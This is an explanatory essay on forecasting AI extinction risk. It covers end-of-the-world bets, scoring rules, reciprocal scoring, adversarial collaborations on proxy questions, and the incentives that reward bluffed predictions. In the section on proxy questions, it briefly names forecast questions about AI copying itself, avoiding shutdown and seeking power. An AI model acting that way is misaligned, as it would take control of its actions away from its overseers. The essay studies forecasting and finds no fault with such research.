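One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the experts, and if he hasn't, it will be only about 1.1 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters. Either result would concern when AGI arrives, and a superforecaster who accepted that it had arrived could still expect humanity to survive.

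## Bets and proxy questions for an event nobody could score

Suppose someone who gives human extinction by 2030 a 30% chance can bet $100 on it at odds of 100 to 1. She loses the $100 if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, she wins $10,000, but she and the person who owes it to her are both dead. No odds would make this bet worth taking, so refusing it doesn't show that she is insincere. The doubter on the other side can only gain, so his eagerness to bet is little evidence of how low his estimate is.

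Scoring rules fail for the same reason. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who believes extinction has probability *q* but reports *r* expects a penalty of (1 − *q*)*r*² + *q*(1 − *r*)². The second term applies only if everyone is dead, so nobody could impose it. That leaves (1 − *q*)*r*², which is smallest at *r* = 0 whatever she believes. She therefore does best by reporting zero, even though the same rule rewards honesty on other questions. Reputation has the same problem, since only people who predicted survival can ever get credit for being right. Researchers and bettors have tried to get around this by paying the pessimist in advance, grading forecasters against each other, and asking about earlier events instead.

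### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 as his side of a bet. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) states that Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Paying up front lets Yudkowsky spend the money before the world ends, if it does.

Under the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote, Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", even if someone argues that they live in a simulation. Caplan also wins if a person in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. Yudkowsky writes in the terms that his real concern is what happens to the resources of the universe that humanity could one day have used. He would still owe Caplan $200 if an AI took those resources and left a few people alive,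 though he would consider that a catastrophe.

The break-even probability of doom depends on how Yudkowsky values money now against money later. He receives $100 for certain and repays $200 only if the world survives. If a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he breaks even when 100 = 200(1 − *p*), so *p* is 50%. With a real interest rate *r* (the rate above inflation) over 13 years, the break-even probability is

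*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Even someone certain that the world would survive could take Caplan's money without losing anything, if they could invest it at a real interest rate of 5.5%. Caplan recognized this and called the deal primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that level.

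We can infer even less from the bet if Yudkowsky can borrow elsewhere, because a bank would also go unpaid if the world ended. He should borrow from whichever lender charges less, whether he puts doom at 1% or 90%. Caplan's estimate doesn't affect his decision either, because any other investment of the $100 would also be worthless if the world ended. He said he would have offered the same odds against the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any case.

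Yudkowsky had another reason to accept the bet. Its terms require Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world to survive and is trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning every bet he makes. This is at least half a joke, but it makes the bet a poor substitute for a stated probability.

A shorter loan is better evidence. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. If it does, Caplan doubles his money in under four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. At a 5% real interest rate, Colburn breaks even only if he puts the probability of doom at about 40%. But someone who needed cash badly enough to pay a 15% real rate would break even at between 12% and 21%.

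A Greg Colbourn, apparently the same man, also took the pessimistic side of a €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In the comments, someone asked whether he could get a loan on better terms. He apparently replied that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, that the rate might rise above 15%, and that he could lose the collateral. So expensive credit could explain part of his apparent confidence in doom.

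Another commenter in the thread pointed out a problem with larger bets. The pessimist seems to have wanted the money for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The commenter argued that he would do better to donate $*X* directly than to lock up $2*X*, plus extra collateral, to have $*X* to donate. The collateral protects the optimist, who otherwise has to trust that someone who expected to be dead will have kept enough money to pay. But it also prevents the pessimist from spending his savings before the predicted catastrophe, and being able to spend them was supposed to make the bet worthwhile. A $100 bet between two well-known people avoids the problem because each has a reputation to protect.

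Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks any sincere one would do. This is some reason to doubt the sincerity of a person who claims to be nearly certain of doom by a particular date. But someone who puts doom by 2030 at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and may care more about preventing the catastrophe than about enjoying the time left.

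If Caplan wins in 2030, we will learn little about who had the better estimate. Someone who gave doom by that date a 10% chance gave survival a 90% chance, and someone who gave doom 0.01% gave survival 99.99%. Survival would therefore favor the second estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used for its long-range questions, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two independent teams, and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, and the organisers can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in.

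Rewarding forecasters for matching each other doesn't obviously make their forecasts true. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the lazy answers are as stable as the careful one. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it arrives at the same number, the others have to do it too if they want to win.

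Careful people don't seem to arrive at the same number on AI extinction, since the tournament's participants still disagreed widely after months of work.

The formal model in the paper also shows where the method can go wrong. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. Her best report is a weighted average of her own estimate of the truth and her guess at what the others will say:

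report = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of others) / (α + π).

If everyone receives noisy but unbiased information, a forecaster expects the others' estimates to match hers on average, so she reports her own estimate. But if she thinks the risk of extinction is 10% and expects the others to say 1%, she reports 5.5% when she gives the two figures equal weight. As the prize grows, her report moves towards 1%, so a prize meant to encourage effort also encourages conformity.

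Karger and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that forecasters with strong records are well calibrated, so their fellow forecasters have no reason to expect a bias. But people disagree about whether this skill carries over to predicting human extinction from AI.

They also address the worry that a forecaster will ignore evidence she thinks the other team hasn't seen. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so someone will almost certainly find it. But a large team doesn't help when both teams have read the same argument and one finds it unconvincing, as often happens with AI risk.

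Researchers tested the method directly in June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, and five people in each group could win $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the forecasters with the best Brier scores. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third, to people drawn by lot.

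The researchers measured errors in standard deviations relative to the third group's average, so a lower score is better. The median was −0.53 for people paid to be right, −0.52 for people paid to match the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of outcomes each person considered plausible, people paid to match the panel did slightly worse than those paid to be right, at −0.51 against −0.61. That difference was statistically significant.

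This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a competent panel as to match the facts. But the questions were due to be settled within four weeks, and anyone could look up the current oil price. In a second study, two teams, each with a dozen strong forecasters, used the method to estimate how 13 US policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues think look good in hindsight. But nobody could score the estimates, because nobody can observe the same pandemic with and without a policy. Extinction forecasts are more like those estimates than like the questions in the first study.

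Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that later forecasters may copy the tournament's published medians. The range of estimates could then narrow without anyone having learned anything, and outsiders may mistake this herding for a growing consensus. An election result can show that forecasters who copied one another were wrong, but nothing similar would correct forecasts of extinction.

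Participants in the tournament stuck to their own forecasts more than they herded. This is a weak defence of the scoring rule, which rewarded them for predicting one another. If they ignored that incentive, their forecasts may be sincere, but the rule can't have made them so.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also proposes using such methods to judge how informative a question is. Forecasters would predict which questions their peers will find most informative, and some of those questions would resolve soon enough for ordinary scoring.

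### Searching for questions that would change minds

A proxy question can be settled soon and is meant to bear on one that nobody can settle in time. Caplan has a bet of this kind with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy passes one of several tests of dramatic change by the end of 2044, with Caplan as the judge. Either man could live to collect, but Karnofsky hadn't decided whether the change would be dramatically good or bad, so the outcome may not reveal much about doom.

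In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better proxies. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Most of the discussion was online. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions they might disagree on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

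The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. No bettor could wait for that to be settled, so the participants looked for substitute questions that would mostly be settled by 2030.

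Two months of this hardly changed anyone's mind. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, not to the discussions. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a survey at the end each side could state the other's best arguments about as well as the other side did.

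### How much a question is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into forecasting questions. They ranked these by *value of information*, a measure of how much a person expects the answer to change her mind. A question about an alarming event can score low if she thinks the event almost certainly won't happen.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* gives a numerical example. A concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She gives an earlier event a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

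The logarithmic score can put a value on the proxy question. At 25%, she expects a penalty of 0.562. If the proxy event happens, she moves to 6.2% and expects a penalty of 0.232. If it doesn't, she moves to 29.7% and expects 0.608. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533, so learning the answer lowers her expected penalty by 0.029. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would lower it by the full 0.562. The question is therefore worth about 5% as much as the oracle.

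The footnote also describes a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives an event a 20% chance. He would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. By the same calculation, his question is worth about 9% of an oracle. These results match the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that at least half the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5% to 10% of an oracle.

A question can be valuable to both people without bringing them closer together. Suppose the sceptic and the concerned participant in the footnote had the same event in mind. They start 24 points apart, and would end up less than 3 points apart if the event happened and 29 points apart if it didn't. Since both give it a 20% chance, the gap they should expect afterwards is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is still 24 points. In general, two people who agree on how likely an answer is can't expect that answer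 to narrow the gap between them. They can expect it to only if they also disagree about the proxy question.

The best question by that standard was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said that several more years of progress without such a finding would make them less worried.

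Otherwise, the two groups found different questions informative. For the concerned, the most informative were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. A survey can easily settle that question, but the answer only helps if the peers have learned something themselves.

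Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed better questions. They didn't ask how participants would react to several surprising events together, so they can't say whether ten such questions would close half the gap or barely more than one does. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how likely any question is to move them far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think her estimate has more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because the average of her possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

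Much of the dispute was about events long after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Events by 2030 would give a sceptic who expects trouble in the 2400s little reason to change his mind.

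The two sides may also interpret the same answer differently. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned participant may imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic imagines a harmless glitch that technically counts. They could already interpret the break-in at Hugging Face in either way. Most of the project's questions will not resolve until 2030, so it is too early to say whether participants will change their estimates by as much as they predicted.

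### Precise questions and relevant ones

In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 a combined probability of 96%. Metaculus defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think forecasts of AI extinction should have no role in policy, accepted the 96% but consider this definition so "watered down" that the answer means little for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers. They write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that if they agreed with the forecast in the ordinary sense of parity, they would want governments to treat the transition to such machines as a global priority.

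An exam has a mark scheme, so people with opposite views of AI can agree on whether a machine passed. The question of whether machines are as intelligent as people is closer to what everyone wants to know, but forecasters would probably still be arguing about the answer in 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasts of effects on society, such as changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, though they admit these are harder to define and measure.

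McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) quantified the loss of relevance in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about events that would change their estimates of extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, then rated a selection of these alongside the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The table shows the value of some of the rated questions as a percentage of the value of an oracle that could say whether extinction will happen by 2100.

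| Question | Origin | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| An AI passes a strict Turing test | Forecasting website | 0.27% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity | Forecasting website | 0.14% |

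The parity question, apparently the one that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, was worth about a forty-fifth as much as the best question. Its exam-based definition may not be the only reason. If a sceptic whose estimate is 1% gives parity a 96% chance, a "yes" can raise her estimate to at most 1%/0.96, or 1.04%, however the question defines parity. A nearly certain event is therefore a poor proxy even when it is relevant. There were only eight raters, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

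The most valuable question on the list is informative because it comes close to describing the catastrophe itself, but it would resolve "yes" only after AI had killed many people. Someone would also have to decide what counts as an ineffectual response.

The second question is an example of how careful drafting can preserve much of a question's relevance. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year. Officials could check most of this from records. But writing such questions took more than 20 interviews and a lot of labour, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for important subjects with ample funding. A person challenged to "make a prediction" in the middle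 of an argument will more likely propose something like the exam question.

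## How a demand for predictions can reward bluffing

Someone asked for a probability in the middle of an argument may not have one. She can admit this and look evasive, or say "30%" and look as if she has worked one out. *Bluffing* means giving a forecast with more confidence or detail than one's information supports, because the audience rewards it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described something close to this in *On Bullshit*. *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) quotes his view that the essence of bullshit is an "indifference to how things really are". A liar must think he knows the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter needs no opinion about it, so what he says may happen to be true. The New Republic's review of Frankfurt's work, also titled *On Bullshit*, argues that the bullshitter still lies about how little he cares. According to Prospect, Frankfurt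 thought bullshit was spreading partly because people believe that citizens of a democracy should have opinions on everything. Expecting every participant in the AI debate to have a p(doom) adds another opinion to that list.

Suppose four people each say there is a 70% chance that AI kills a million people by 2035. Lena believes the chance is 20% but says 70% to frighten legislators, so she is lying. Marcus believes 70% because of a careful study that is later found to contain a data error, so he has made an honest mistake. Nadia believes 70% after reading two alarming articles, so she is sincere but overconfident. Oscar has no estimate and says 70% because it sounds informed, so he is bluffing. The same four types could exist among doubters who say 0.01%, with the liar trying to reassure investors.

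If 2035 passes without such a disaster, all four get the same Brier penalty of 0.49, so their scores can't be used to distinguish them. To accuse someone of bluffing is to make a claim about their motives, which a forecast alone rarely reveals. It is easier to identify which rewards encourage bluffing, including by people who have an estimate but exaggerate it to win credit.

### When only the best forecast wins

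Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance of happening. The one with the best Brier score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If they all honestly report 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. The table shows what one of them can expect if she changes her report while the other nine stay at 60%.

| Her report | Chance of winning | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
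| 0% | 40% | 0.6000 |
| 59% | 40% | 0.2401 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.2400 |
| 61% | 60% | 0.2401 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.4000 |

Raising her forecast by one percentage point gives her the best score whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises from 10% to 60%. The Brier rule is proper, so it still penalises her for misreporting, but the expected penalty is only 0.0001, and the prize depends only on rank.

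The other nine now have a chance of about 4% each, and any of them can take the 60% chance by saying 62%. The bidding continues towards 100%, but not everyone stays there. If all ten claimed certainty, each would be back at 10%, and someone who dropped to 99% would win alone if the event didn't happen. Once six forecasters say 100% and four say 0%, nobody can gain by changing their forecast, and an audience would see sharp disagreement among ten people who all believe the same thing.

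The average of those ten reports is still 60%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a related theoretical result in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. So the exaggeration does the most harm to people who trust a single forecaster.

Forecasters usually care about accuracy as well as rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want both to score well and to beat a rival, and found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler also showed how a decision maker can correct for this exaggeration, which presumably requires some idea of how competitive the forecasters are.

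At least one winner has described playing this way. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, runs a yearly contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organisers of such a contest want good basketball forecasts, but Landgraf spent some of his effort forecasting the other contestants.

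*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes the general strategy as accepting a worse expected score in return for a more variable one. This should be less attractive in a longer contest, because each exaggeration slightly worsens the expected score and luck averages out over more forecasts. But the basketball tournament has more than sixty games, and Landgraf still found exaggerating worthwhile.

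When the contest is over dates, it rewards people for naming different dates, but not necessarily extreme ones. To adapt an example from Witkowski and colleagues, suppose three people think artificial general intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2047, and the public will remember only whoever came closest. If all three name the start of 2037, each has a one-in-three chance of being remembered. If one names the start of 2036 instead, she has a 47.5% chance, because she comes closest if it arrives before the middle of 2036. Naming the start of 2027 would give her only a 25% chance.

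### Staying close to the consensus

Other rewards make forecasts more alike. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares contests with ordinary reputation, where clients or employers use the forecast and the outcome to judge how good the forecaster's information was.

Suppose economists generally expect growth of 2%, but one economist's private research points to 6%. If she trusts the two figures equally, her honest forecast is 4%. A client who assumes she is honest can infer from that forecast that her research pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of about 4%, and if she is right, her research will look poor. She therefore forecasts 3%, so that the client will infer that her research pointed to 4%. In a winner-take-all contest, she would instead forecast more than 4%, because she would have fewer rivals with similar forecasts if growth turned out to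 be high.

If clients understand that concern for reputation can bias forecasts towards the consensus, they stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this concern then no longer causes that bias, but makes forecasts less precise than honest ones would be. So wanting to look competent can make a forecaster vague even when her audience pays close attention.

Newswise described a laboratory experiment on this kind of reputation, in which participants misreported 51% of the time when the starting odds were 6 to 4 and 63% when they were 8 to 2. This fits the theory, because agreeing with the general expectation is safer when that expectation is stronger.

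The studies of professional forecasters that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found errors more like those expected in a contest. For AI, whether people shift their predictions toward or away from the consensus probably depends on whose approval they want. A commentator who depends on public attention gains by standing out. A researcher may find it safer to stay close to colleagues' estimates of the risk, whether those are all near 1% or all near 50%.

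### Whom audiences believe

In public debate, the audience decides what to reward. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment from their earlier paper *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They told people that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987 and asked them to compare two estimates of that number, "140–150" and "50–300". Although only the second range contains the correct answer, 90% preferred the first.

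That preference is more reasonable than it sounds. The narrow range's midpoint is off by 14 countries and the wide range's by 16, and a range from 50 to 300 is useless for most purposes. But the preference gives people who answer such questions a reason to sound precise, however much or little they know. Yaniv and Foster point out that timing strengthens this incentive, because listeners can appreciate a precise answer at once but usually find out only later whether it was accurate.

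People give ranges that are too narrow. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 participants 42 general-knowledge questions and had them answer each with a range they were 95% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained the answer 43% of the time, and the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another group, told to answer as if a friend had asked the questions in casual conversation, gave ranges of about the same width. Since neither group had an obvious reason to bluff, much of the narrowness is probably honest overconfidence or conversational habit.

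Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise (24 stocks, according to Wake Forest University, 2001). One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. The advisers' confidence affected how much the students thought each adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how often they thought each had been right.

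Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that advisers sometimes knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit or think that admitting uncertainty would hurt them.

Confidence can lose its advantage when an error comes to light. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. In one, as summarised by the British Psychological Society, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible. In two experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched her accuracy.

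Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether the opportunity to check explains the difference. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs. A fictional adviser then gave an estimate, and participants could revise their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. At each confidence level, half the advisers were always right and half were always wrong. One group of participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, a second could buy this information, and a third never learned it. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate.

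| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the other two were. When the information was free, participants rated the confident adviser who was always wrong as the least credible. When it was for sale, confidence made participants less likely to check. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

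*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Exposing errors deters bluffing only if bluffers fail the test, and a forecaster can game a test that measures only calibration. Suppose she gave sixteen events a 70% chance and fourteen of them happened, which is too many for good calibration. She can fix this by giving a 70% chance to four more events that she knows won't happen. Her calibration is then perfect, because exactly 70% of the twenty events happened, even though the four added forecasts were absurd.

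That trick requires events whose outcomes she already knows. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster doesn't need such knowledge. In a simplified version of their method, she gives only probabilities that are multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and records how often the events given each probability happen.

1. If the tally for some number matches it, or she hasn't used that number yet, she gives that number again.
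2. If no tally matches, she looks for two neighbouring numbers, say 40% and 50%, where events she gave 40% have happened too often and events she gave 50% have happened too seldom. There must be such a pair, because events at 0% can only happen too often and events at 100% only too seldom, so the error changes direction somewhere in between.
3. She chooses between the two numbers at random, with odds that depend on the size of the two errors.

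If the event happens, it makes the tally for 40% worse or the tally for 50% better, depending on which number she drew. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. On average these effects almost cancel out, so her errors stay small relative to the number of forecasts. In the long run, for each probability she uses often, the events she assigns it happen at about that rate, to within roughly the gap between neighbouring numbers.

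The forecaster has to choose her forecasts at random because an opponent who controlled the weather could otherwise predict them. He could make it rain whenever she gave rain less than 50% and keep it dry whenever she gave it more, and her forecasts would be badly calibrated. If he has to decide on the weather before she draws her forecast, he can't do this, and she passes the calibration test whatever he decides.

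The theorem doesn't show that she would pass other tests. Under the Brier score, each of the four absurd forecasts gets a penalty of 0.49. If 20% of the events happen, with no pattern she could exploit, the Foster–Vohra method gives her an average penalty of about 0.16. Anna averaged the same in the earlier example by repeating the base rate, while Ben, who could tell likely events from unlikely ones, averaged 0.07. Comparing her score with an informed forecaster's on the same questions would therefore expose her ignorance.

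The method also requires a long series of questions, with each answer known before she makes the next forecast, so nobody could use it on a dozen AI questions that all resolve in 2030. A bluffer in the AI debate is more likely to choose questions that suit her, as in the trick with the four absurd forecasts.

### When nobody keeps score

Dropping the demand for predictions would not stop people from speaking without regard for the truth, because vague claims are rewarded too. Someone who says "AI could cause serious disruption in the coming years" can gain credit but can't lose it, like a market pundit who takes credit for every sell-off. A dated forecast can also lose them credit, so a pundit who only wants credit has no reason to make one.

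According to Leong (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock persuaded political experts to make 28,000 testable predictions, which rarely did better than chance. Journalists still described the forecasters as experts, and policymakers listened to them. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also catalogues the excuses experts gave when their predictions failed, such as that the event had almost happened or that it would still happen later. A forecaster who has named no date can use the second excuse indefinitely.

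The economist Alex Tabarrok defended betting as a remedy for bluffing in a 2012 blog post, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. Shortly before that year's US presidential election, Nate Silver's forecasting model gave Barack Obama a roughly 80% chance of winning, while the television host Joe Scarborough insisted that the race was a toss-up. Silver offered Scarborough a $1,000 bet at even odds, with the loser to donate the money to charity. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which published Silver's forecasts, criticised him for it. Tabarrok thought journalists should bet more often, because a bet costs bluffers more than it costs people who mean what they say.

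If Scarborough really thought the race was even, he would expect to lose nothing on average. If he privately agreed with Silver's 80%, he should expect to lose 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $600, and this expected loss is the tax.

An even-odds bet penalises people for taking the wrong side, but not for exaggerating their confidence. Someone who thinks an event is 51% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely would both accept the bet. A bet penalises exaggeration only if it uses the odds the person has stated. Someone who claims 90% should be willing to pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If he believes 60%, he thinks the ticket is worth $60, so he expects to lose $30 by buying it. He might gladly accept that loss if the exaggeration gets him onto television. Refusing a bet on extinction, however, is not evidence of bluffing.

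### From stocks and witnesses to AI

The contest arithmetic applies to any subject where people compete for a single prize. Landgraf shows that a competitor may act on it, and the adviser experiments show that many students favour confident people whose accuracy they can't check. None of these experiments concerned AI, so it is an inference that audiences for AI forecasts react the same way, and a further inference that forecasters respond by bluffing.

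Some observations from the AI debate are consistent with this. Zitron kept a large audience despite his failed predictions, B.T. apparently presented what Christiano called a risk as a certainty, and the most worried participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave especially extreme forecasts only for the long run. But Zitron's readers may like his prose, B.T.'s editor may have misread a report, and the tournament participants may sincerely have held an unusual view of the long run.

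To test whether demanding predictions causes bluffing, a researcher could ask randomly chosen AI experts for a p(doom) to publish under their names and ask others for one in confidence. Van Zant (2021) explores a similar contrast in advice-giving, between advisers who have an audience and people who make decisions in private. If the published estimates were more extreme, that would be evidence that experts were competing to stand out, and if they clustered more tightly, that would be evidence of a pull towards consensus. An expert who had no estimate could still invent one in private, so the comparison would miss some bluffing.

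The experiment by Sah and colleagues suggests that the danger of rewarding bluffs is greatest with forecasts of extinction. Readers of AI benchmark forecasts are like the group that got free information, because the forecasts settle within a few years and anyone can look up the results. Readers of extinction forecasts are like the group that got none, and in that group confident advisers had by far the most influence, whether they were right or wrong.

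### Rewarding something other than boldness

The simplest remedy is to give people credit for their scores instead of their rank. If credit is proportional to the score, the woman in the ten-person contest expects to lose credit by reporting anything other than 60%. But audiences like to know who won. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking one winner makes honesty strictly the best choice for everybody. Such a rule can produce only a finite number of results, but there are infinitely many possible reports, so some false report must do at least as well as the true one.

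Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery instead, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With ten forecasters, each starts at 10% and gains or loses a tenth of the difference between her score and the average of the others. If the woman in the example claims 100% while the others report 60%, her expected chance of winning falls from 10% to 8.4%. But even a perfect forecaster would win a single question at most 20% of the time. For independent questions, they suggest running a separate lottery on each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which almost always picks the best forecaster if there are enough questions. Their lotteries can't use the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no upper limit. That is a drawback for AI risk, where many of the disputed probabilities are close to zero.

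Permission to abstain would help people like Oscar. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even though they were free to be vague. When "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid this conflict. But if abstaining carries no penalty and every forecast does, nobody will forecast. A better method is to score people against a default, such as the base rate, and count an abstention as zero. Under the Brier rule, someone who believes *q* when the default is *b* then expects to gain (*q* − *b*)² by reporting honestly. If Oscar knows nothing beyond a default of 10% and says 70%, he expects to lose 0.36, so he does better to abstain. For extinction, there is no agreed default, and nobody could enforce the penalty.

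A rule for scoring ranges should penalize width as well as misses. Under a standard rule, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the size of any miss for a 90% range, or 40 times for a 95% range. If the two estimates of United Nations membership had been 90% ranges, "140–150", which missed by 9, would have received a penalty of 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and "50–300" a penalty of 250, so the majority would have been right to prefer the narrow one. If they had been 95% ranges, the narrow one would have received 370 and lost. Whether a narrow estimate is a bluff depends on how much confidence comes with it, so forecasters should always state the probability attached to a range.

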